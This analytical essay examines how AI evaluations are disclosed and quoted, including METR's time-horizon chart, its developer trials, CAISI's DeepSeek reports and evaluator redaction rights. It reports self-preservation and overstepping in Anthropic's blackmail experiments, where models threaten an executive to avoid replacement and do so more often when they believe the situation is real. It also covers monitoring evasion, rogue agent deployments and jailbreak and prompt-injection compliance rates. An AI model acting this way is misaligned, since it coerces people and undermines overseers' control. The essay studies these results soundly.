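Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. For the o3 and Claude reports, two of the researchers graded each test independently, and all three then settled the differences. For the Gemini report, only one researcher did the initial grading.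 They also invited the companies to object. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, which was published after the reports, so the developers had no chance to follow it.

The Claude report met at most 11 of the 23 criteria for any one test, even counting partial credit. The Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test but 8 of 22 for another, so the company disclosed more about the first test than the second.

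For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report earned partial or full credit on at least one test. Developers could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other. On the virology test, for example, Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two developers did the reverse.

None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria, which included providing a sample question, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion about the model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing a sample question with the dangerous words removed, so fear of helping criminals can't fully explain why the reports left one out. Anthropic gave only the name and a general description of its private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", so readers couldn't tell whether the model had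 to recall facts or plan an attack.

Anthropic published a threshold for each test. Reed and colleagues would like developers also to explain how the results combine, for example whether a model has to pass one threshold or four before the company raises its risk rating. They do not insist on a binding formula, since the science is young and a developer may have good reasons to change its mind. Publishing an indicative list in advance would still make it harder for a developer to change the criteria unnoticed.

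One of their examples shows how an omission can change the meaning of a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used questions with a single correct choice. SecureBio, which designed the test, later published a recommended version that requires a model to identify every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format but did not explain that the easier questions might hide a difference between the models.

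Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the graph, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. They note with their graph that the humans took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, which favors the model in that comparison.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 and found that they described the tests much more fully than the evaluators' circumstances. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (a full account), the reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process. Only three reports mentioned selection or pay, and they mostly described people hired as a human comparison, not the evaluators.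 No report stated when its findings would expire.

Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies. Only two required or recommended disclosing the evaluators' access and resources, so evaluators had little official reason to disclose them.

The Evaluation Cards project collects published scores for thousands of models. According to its guide for policymakers, only about 3% of the scores come with complete documentation of the test setup. The collection includes many kinds of benchmarks, so this figure can't be compared directly with the grades for biological tests. An undocumented score may be correct, but a regulator who doubts it can't repeat the test to check.

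It isn't clear whether reporting is getting better. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports had become more detailed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers outside evaluations, describes public reporting as inconsistent and cites analyses that found a decline in quality. Both could be right, because a developer can write more about its own tests while mentioning outside evaluators only in general terms.

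### Can a complete report still be wrong?

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can meet their standard even if its tests are badly flawed and its conclusion is wrong. They grade only whether readers have enough information to notice the flaws, and they warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe.

Their scoring rules give a developer full credit even if it states that it did not decide in advance how to interpret its results, or explains why it never compared its automatic marker with human markers. In theory, a developer could use an easy quiz, an unchecked marker and one afternoon of elicitation, and still receive a perfect grade by disclosing all of this in the required detail, even though such an evaluation could not support a conclusion that the model was harmless.

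In the standard's defence, any competent outsider who reads the report would see this, whereas a vaguer report would have hidden it. But policymakers often read evaluations only at a high level, according to the experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed. A developer could advertise "full marks for transparency" to people who will take it to mean "safe". Anyone who publishes a STREAM grade should therefore state next to it that it measures disclosure.

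Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a disclosure is true. Staufer and colleagues concede this and point out that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional lawsuits. A checklist helps with both because it leads developers to make specific statements. A court could check a claim of 240 hours of elicitation work against the company's records more easily than it could check "we tested the model extensively".

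A developer might also learn to fill in the form without disclosing much. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. Almost any paragraph could answer "Does it describe how the test was developed?", but a question about the test writers' experience can only be answered with a fact.

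Longer reports create a different problem, because they give selective readers more to choose from. In the table of invented results described earlier, the model's best score under the most generous conditions is 81.9%, and its standard average is 47.3%. A campaigner could quote the higher figure as the model's ability, while the developer could quote the lower one from the same report.

McCaslin and colleagues respond to the concern about length by arguing that developers can meet many of the criteria in a few sentences. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that a detailed report lets readers distinguish well-supported conclusions from tentative ones. A short summary can also be selective, since developers and evaluators may disagree about which findings to include, and useful context may be left out.

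On balance, the longer report seems easier to defend. Anyone can check the campaigner's 81.9% against the table and see that it was the best result under special conditions. Publishing only 47.3% would have prevented misuse of the higher figure, but readers would not have learned that a determined user might get 63.7%. The developer can reduce the problem by choosing the headline figure before the test.

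### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

A clear and complete report may still have no effect on the model. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence that developers respond to outside evaluations. It collected 449 reports published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings in them.

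They then narrowed these to 211 unfavourable results, each about a particular model or developer, that might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the authors' criteria for a significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the developer for 154 of the 179 (86%).

They counted a company as having responded only if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it with the finding. A company that quietly repaired a weakness the next day would not count, nor would one that announced "improved safeguards" without mentioning the evaluator. Companies sometimes have reasons to withhold these details, since a detailed announcement can show attackers where to look.

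The study therefore can't show how often developers ignored a danger, though it would be easy to misquote it as "AI companies ignore 86% of safety warnings". A company could mislead people just as easily by announcing that only 211 of 1,120 findings were unfavourable, because the other 909 include findings that did not fit the authors' definition but are not necessarily good news. The authors conclude that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses that outsiders can attribute and verify.

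It is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on these reports when a developer doesn't disclose whether it fixed a reported weakness. If a customer reads that testers broke through a model's safeguards in March, and the company has published nothing since, she can't tell whether the weakness is still there in June. Governments have not filled the gap. The paper reports that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

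A Belfer Center paper compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. Most of these procedures need a law or the developer's consent, but an evaluator can request a response on its own, much as GAO's auditors ask officials for comments. It can number each serious finding, ask the developer to say by a fixed date what it has changed, and publish the answer or report that none came. A developer that had quietly fixed a weakness would then have a reason to disclose the fix.

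## Four AI evaluations and how they were quoted

Most AI evaluations never reach people outside the field, but four from 2025 did. METR produced two, and the US government and Anthropic produced one each. Politicians, journalists and forecasters have quoted them, so readers can compare the full reports with the summaries, the headlines and the arguments people later based on them.

### METR's time-horizon chart

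METR published the chart in March 2025 with the paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. To make it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has a model attempt the same tasks several times. METR then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take humans longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

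A technical post by METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve, which is equivalent to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented model with a horizon of eight hours and β = 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a two-hour task, 50% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task.

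In the questions and answers on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with the current chart, METR explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is. Many people instead take an eight-hour horizon to mean that the model can work alone for eight hours. A model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. METR also says that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do all the intellectual work a person could do in two hours. The people who set the times were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

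Even the 50% figure is easy to misunderstand. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who gave it a two-hour task wouldn't necessarily have a 50% chance of success, because the task might be one it always fails.

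METR's own wording made these mistakes easier. In a blog summary, it proposed to measure AI by "the length of tasks AI agents can complete". That phrase leaves out whose time METR measured, the 50% success rate and the kind of task. The definition in the paper's abstract includes the humans and the 50%. A later edition has a better title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Because the title includes "software", someone quoting it has to delete the limit on purpose to leave it out. The press-release experiments suggest that including a limit in this way works better than adding a separate caveat.

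The press simplified further. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. METR had found only that the time horizon on the tasks in its collection doubled every seven months. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributed a doubling time of four months to the original chart, although the original paper gave seven.

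Others used the chart to support much larger claims. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes enthusiasts citing it as evidence that human-level AI is close, and people worried about AI citing it as evidence of coming disaster. It also describes company bosses changing strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, uses a 2026 update to estimate that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It describes this pace as suggestive of a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, but also as likely to slow.

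Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, published a note with METR in January 2026 on the chart's limits. METR had given Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. Kwa wrote that he couldn't tell whether the model's real horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half. He also wrote that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software tasks. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over, since the remaining failures may take longer to fix.

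Kwa still defended the long-run trend, which he considered more important than any one model's horizon. But a reader of the chart naturally notices the newest and highest point, which is the least certain.

MIT Technology Review followed in February 2026 with an article that called the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx telling the magazine's reporter that people were "reading too much into the graph". METR recommended the article as "particularly nuanced" in its progress report (METR, 2026). People could link to Kwa's note or the article to correct a misreading, but both appeared at least ten months after the chart.

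### A correction, and two kinds of criticism

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a software error that had made every fitted curve slightly too flat, which raised the horizon estimates for the strongest models. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR's technical post on the mistake also shows what happens under other assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected horizon of about 12 hours.

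| Change to the calculation | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Opus 4.6 falls to about 7 hours |
| Pretend the model solved every task under 15 minutes | Opus 4.6 falls to 9 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | The strongest models fall by perhaps 30%, but possibly by nothing or by 60% |

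The second row is strange because a model that did strictly better would get a lower horizon. An occasional failure on a very easy task flattens the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% further to the right. METR says most of the reasonable alternatives stay within its published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

METR handled this error well. It stated the error's size and which models were affected, and anyone who wants to use the 20% against METR will find larger uncertainties in the same post. But someone who sees only a screenshot of the chart won't learn about any of them.

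In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care in METR's paper but accused METR of dropping the qualifications in its blog and tweets. They also objected to the graph's vertical axis. The time a person needs to count words depends mainly on how long the passage is, so a tester could choose word-counting and question-answering tasks that gave the same model a horizon of 30 seconds or 20 minutes. They concluded that nobody should use the graph to predict what future AI will be able to do.

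The statistician William Fithian later tested how well human time tracks difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for models. Outside that range, the relationship is close to the one METR assumes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Marcus and Davis were right that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty, but Fithian's results don't support their view that the axis makes hardly any sense.

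In *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, Nathan Witkin focused on how METR obtained its human completion times. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and Witkin estimated that there were about three successful attempts per task. METR paid by the hour, with speed bonuses that he thought were too uncertain to make most people hurry. In one comparison, the engineers who maintained METR's code were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it hired to set the times. Witkin also pointed out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the "messiest" half of the tasks, which most closely resemble real work, and he thought METR should have led with that result.

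Witkin concluded that "the METR graph cannot be saved". One reader replied that the chart contained some information, so the useful question was how much it should change anyone's mind. Others argued that if all the human times were too long, the axis would be wrong but the growth rate would stay the same. Witkin answered that the errors might differ between short and long tasks. If specialists would have done the long tasks much faster and the short ones only a little faster, growth would look faster than it was.

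METR's own documents give this objection some support. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) states that only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. An earlier forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, complained that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where most of 2025's progress took place. Replying to another critic's post, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author of the paper explained that good tasks are expensive and that METR had made roughly the fewest it could.

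An independent analysis in November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), settled part of the argument by recalculating the chart with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. Confidence intervals for individual models widened by 14%, and a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons longer, the opposite of the bias Witkin expected. But the analysis couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler says could change the doubling time. Witkin's objection about differences between short and long tasks therefore remains open.

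In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, because the strongest models had reached the end of the collection. On 20 November it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving at work that a computer can check, but METR staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

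Extrapolations from METR's chart are less reliable than the chart itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than forecasts based on the chart had implied. Naam's title is harsher than his argument, since he accepts that METR measured benchmark performance and criticises people for applying the results to ordinary work.

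### METR's trial with software developers

The time-horizon chart became popular with people who expect rapid progress. Four months later METR published a result that their opponents liked much better.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

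The researchers randomised tasks instead of people, so they could compare each developer's work with and without AI, and a fast programmer couldn't distort the result by ending up in one group. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval about 2% to 39%). They had expected to save 24% of their time and afterwards still believed they had saved 20%.

METR seems to have expected misquotation, because its announcement included a table of claims for which the trial gave no evidence. One was that AI fails to speed up most software developers. METR never claimed that the 16 developers in its trial were typical. The table also listed the claims that AI fails to help people outside software, that later tools would fail to help the same developers, and that those developers could not use the existing tools better.

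Reuters headlined its report "AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds", which kept two of the limits. Ars Technica kept "open source". The Register wrote that AI coding tools "make developers slower", which dropped the limits and generalized from 16 people to all developers. Critics could use the table to show exactly which limit The Register had ignored, but the table was separate from the 19% figure, so headline writers could omit it.

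The paper's title includes the qualifiers "Early-2025", "Experienced" and "Open-Source". Of these, only the date is certain to matter more as time passes, and all three headlines omit it. Anyone who quotes the 19% figure as evidence about late-2026 tools is applying a result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to much stronger models.

Some defenders of AI tools dismissed the trial because it had only 16 participants. The small sample is a reason not to generalise to all developers, but the 246 randomised tasks still make the trial a useful test of whether AI slowed these 16 down. A better objection is that more than half of them had never used Cursor before. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI, but one case isn't enough to show that practice was the reason.

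METR began a larger trial in August 2025, and in February 2026 it published the results under the title *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

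The new trial also made AI look less useful than it was. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have affected who took part.

METR thought AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but called its data weak evidence for the size of the change. It began considering other designs, such as shorter experiments and trials that randomise developers instead of tasks. METR put the change of design in the title, which made it harder to quote the 18% as a simple reversal of the 19%. Someone who wants to argue that AI is useless can still quote only the first trial.

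### The US government on DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. On 30 September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

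Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it more strongly in the second paragraph of the same press release: "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He added that this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December about another Chinese model, makes the first claim easy to check. It gives these scores, in per cent, for DeepSeek's best model at the time and three of the American models.

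| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
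| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

Lutnick's phrase "far behind" is fair for hacking, where the best American model led by at least 30 points. On MMLU-Pro, the gap was about one point. American AI led because GPT-5 and Opus 4 had the top scores between them, but DeepSeek V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks and gpt-oss on six.

His remark about foreign AI went further beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company, DeepSeek. A French model, for example, may have none of DeepSeek's weaknesses.

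CAISI overstated the cost result in its own summary. It announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than "comparable U.S. models", but its evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average at a similar level of performance. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the full evaluation explains this comparison and acknowledges its limitations. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* identified the American model as GPT-5 mini, but opened with the broader claim that DeepSeek trailed far behind on both performance and cost.

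In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Software agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. The release gives both percentages for jailbreaking but only the ratio for hidden instructions, so readers can't tell whether the rates were 1% and 12% or 5% and 60%.

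Journalists and politicians quickly used these findings. Ticong (2025) repeated Lutnick's warning alongside the results in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Congressman Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. This was a reasonable use of the security findings, since an agency worried about hijacked AI agents has little reason to care how DeepSeek did in mathematics.

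Some developers attacked the evaluation as propaganda. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford (2025) called it a political hit piece and stressed that NIST had found no backdoor or spyware. This matters to readers who took "national security" to mean that the models were spying on their users. But it does not address what CAISI tested, because an agent that obeys a stranger's instructions can leak passwords without containing any spyware. Lutnick's statement let critics like Hartford point to a political motive, however sound the measurements were.

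NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, covers a newer model and was much harder to attack in this way. It contains no statement by a minister. It describes V4 as the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested and puts it about eight months behind the best American ones. It also finds that V4 was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks, and it gives the full range, from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

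CAISI explained how it had chosen that competitor, GPT-5.4 mini, and why it left two benchmarks out of the cost comparison. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to show that it had set up the model properly. It also committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. CAISI showed DeepSeek's figures, which put V4 about level with American models released two months earlier, beside its own less favourable ones.

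The "eight months" figure still depends on a weighting choice that most people quoting it won't notice. CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight, so the single abstract reasoning benchmark counts as much as all three mathematics benchmarks combined. V4 scored 46% on abstract reasoning, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5, but at least 96% on each mathematics benchmark. Someone who mainly needs mathematics would find the gap much smaller than the headline figure suggests, and can work this out because CAISI published the weights and scores.

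In June 2026, US senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He cited both DeepSeek evaluations, asked for publication to continue where possible, and argued that the research helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The earlier report had evidently led Budd to support CAISI, though he valued it for roughly the conclusion that Lutnick had attached to it.

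### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues. They tested whether models from several developers would act against the company they worked for if given a strong enough reason.

In the best-known scenario, a model manages email at a fictional company and has instructions to pursue a particular goal. It reads that an executive named Kyle plans to replace it that afternoon with a system that has a different goal. Other emails show that Kyle is having an affair. The model can send emails without approval, so it can threaten to expose him unless he cancels the replacement.

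The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

Anthropic wrote that it had seen no evidence of this behaviour in real deployments. It also said it had deliberately limited the models' options so that they had to choose between failing at their goal and doing harm. A model with access to a real employee's inbox would have many harmless ways to object, and would probably not find an affair to exploit.

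The percentages are therefore rates for one scripted scenario. They show that the models have a weakness, but not how often the conditions that expose it occur in practice. Even so, Fortune reported in its headline that leading models showed an "up to 96% blackmail rate" when something threatened their goals or existence. The headline mentioned the threat but left out that Anthropic had built the situation to make blackmail the obvious move. The wording "in 96 of 100 runs of a scripted test" would have been harder to present as a general habit of AI models.

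Alarmed readers could correctly say that models from competing companies had all done something their developers did not want. Because Anthropic tested other companies' models as well as its own, nobody could dismiss the result as a fault peculiar to Claude. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its rivals' blackmail rates, which invites suspicion. It partly addressed this by reporting that its own model had one of the two worst scores and by releasing the code so that others could repeat the test.

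Other readers thought the experiment was contrived. In the Ars Technica article *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, Benj Edwards (2025) argued that such scenarios explained the outputs. A model trained on many stories may continue the plot when someone hands it a secret and a deadline. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised the field more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025). They compared research on AI scheming with old claims that apes had learned language, and objected that the research relied on anecdotes, used weak control conditions and often described models as if they had human motives.

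These are good reasons to doubt that the behaviour is evidence of a model's "motives", but weaker reasons to ignore it, because an email containing a threat does the same damage whether the model meant it or was completing a familiar plot. The critics' strongest argument is that real offices rarely resemble the test scenario, and Anthropic concedes much of this in its caveat about real deployments.

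Readers can cite one of Anthropic's own results either to dismiss the blackmail findings or to raise alarm about them. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. Dismissive readers can point out that the model often recognised the setup as artificial, while alarmed readers can reply that it behaved worse when it took the situation to be real, so ordinary tests may make models look safer than they are. Neither group can be sure, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

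### How far four cases can take an author

These four evaluations are famous, some of them because people misquoted them, so they can't show how often readers distort AI evaluations in general. METR and CAISI have published many results that hardly anyone outside the field noticed, and those may have been quoted accurately or not at all.

These cases also can't prove that better wording caused better coverage. CAISI's 2026 report was more careful than its 2025 one, but it also had no minister's statement and reported no security tests, which had supplied much of the drama in 2025. METR's Q&A and Kwa's note appeared after the chart had spread, so we don't know what effect they would have had on the first day.

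The cases show where particular claims changed. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI's own summary broadened the cost claim before any journalist saw it, and an editor could have prevented that by writing "one comparable U.S. model". No edit to the technical report could have stopped Lutnick from saying that America dominates; for that, CAISI would have needed the right to publish its findings without him.

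A better test of wording would compare every evaluation that METR and CAISI published in a year, including the obscure ones, with a random sample of the articles that cite it.

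## Who controls the text of an outside evaluation

An outside evaluator can test a company's unreleased models only if the company gives it access, and companies usually want some say over what it publishes in return. They may ask for a right of approval, which lets them block the whole report, or a right of redaction, which lets them remove passages. They may also keep the right to withdraw partway through and take their data with them. Readers rarely see the contract, so it matters a great deal whether the evaluator is allowed to tell them that a company used one of these rights.

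Suppose an evaluator finds that a model evaded its developer's monitoring in 3 of 50 trials, and the developer removes that result from the report. If the evaluator may write "The developer removed one result that affects our conclusion", readers know to be cautious, though not about what. If the evaluator can't mention the removal, readers will assume the report is complete and be more reassured than they should be.

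### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used and monitored AI.

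METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR calls this arrangement a meaningful improvement, because earlier agreements required it to submit certain reports to companies for approval.

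The companies in METR's pilot could withdraw at any time before they approved the release of any non-public information, and nobody would have announced their withdrawal. A US federal agency, by contrast, can comment on the draft of an audit it dislikes but can't withdraw from the audit.

For example, if six companies joined such a pilot and their agents evaded monitoring in 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 40% of trials, the average would be about 17%. If the two companies with the highest rates read their private reports and left, the average for the other four would be 7.5%. Every sentence of the public report could be accurate, and the industry would still look less than half as risky as it was. All four companies named in METR's report stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left.

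An evaluator who argues too hard over one deletion could also lose everything else the company had agreed to share. METR admits that it needs good working relationships with companies, and that this need affected the design of the pilot and its later decisions. For example, METR set a relatively high bar for challenging a redaction.

METR opened the report with a "redaction summary statement". In it, METR states that, except where the text notes otherwise, no company removed further information that was important to METR's conclusions. If something important is missing, METR has to "qualify" the statement, somewhat like an accountant qualifying an opinion on a set of books.

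The companies cut a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't mention each cut because it judged that the conclusions stood without them. A company that told customers "METR confirms we held nothing back" would therefore be claiming more than the statement supports.

METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim about a company because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". That is a good reason to cut a claim, but METR doesn't say whether it applied the same test to flattering ones. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a customer choosing between two of them would want such comparisons.

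An opponent could turn this into "METR admits hiding unflattering claims about AI companies". METR gave its reason in the same sentence as the admission, so anyone who checks the quotation will find it. A reader commenting on the summary made a fairer criticism: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer rules for future assessments on what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

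Readers would learn less if a company allowed only a short public summary. If an evaluator wrote a 60-page private report and a two-page public summary, and could not disclose the redactions separately, the summary would have to omit most of the report anyway. Readers couldn't tell whether a finding was missing because it was minor or because the company had removed it. In the four-company report, by contrast, METR left a cut unmentioned only if it thought the cut was unimportant.

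### Anthropic's three tiers

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in October how it would do this. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

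How freely Anthropic's outside evaluators may publish depends on their tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biological-risk non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

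METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has given up the right to block their reports and can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

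That last right would have been useful in the earlier pilot. Readers can better judge a redaction when they are told, for example, "Anthropic removed two figures about model architecture, and we agree that they were sensitive" or "Anthropic removed a failed safety test as an architecture detail, and we disagree." The list of categories may still be open to dispute, though, because CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes redactions "covering areas such as" those three, which doesn't clearly rule out others.

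The lowest tier has the weakest terms, and it covers a subject where the public has good reason to want to hear any bad news. Anthropic has an obvious reason to be careful with biology, since a detailed finding might help someone make a weapon. But a right to refuse permission to publish lets Anthropic withhold embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones. If it approved seven of ten narrow reviews, readers would see seven and have no way of knowing about the other three. With only a right to remove dangerous details, Anthropic could prevent that harm and readers would still see the verdict.

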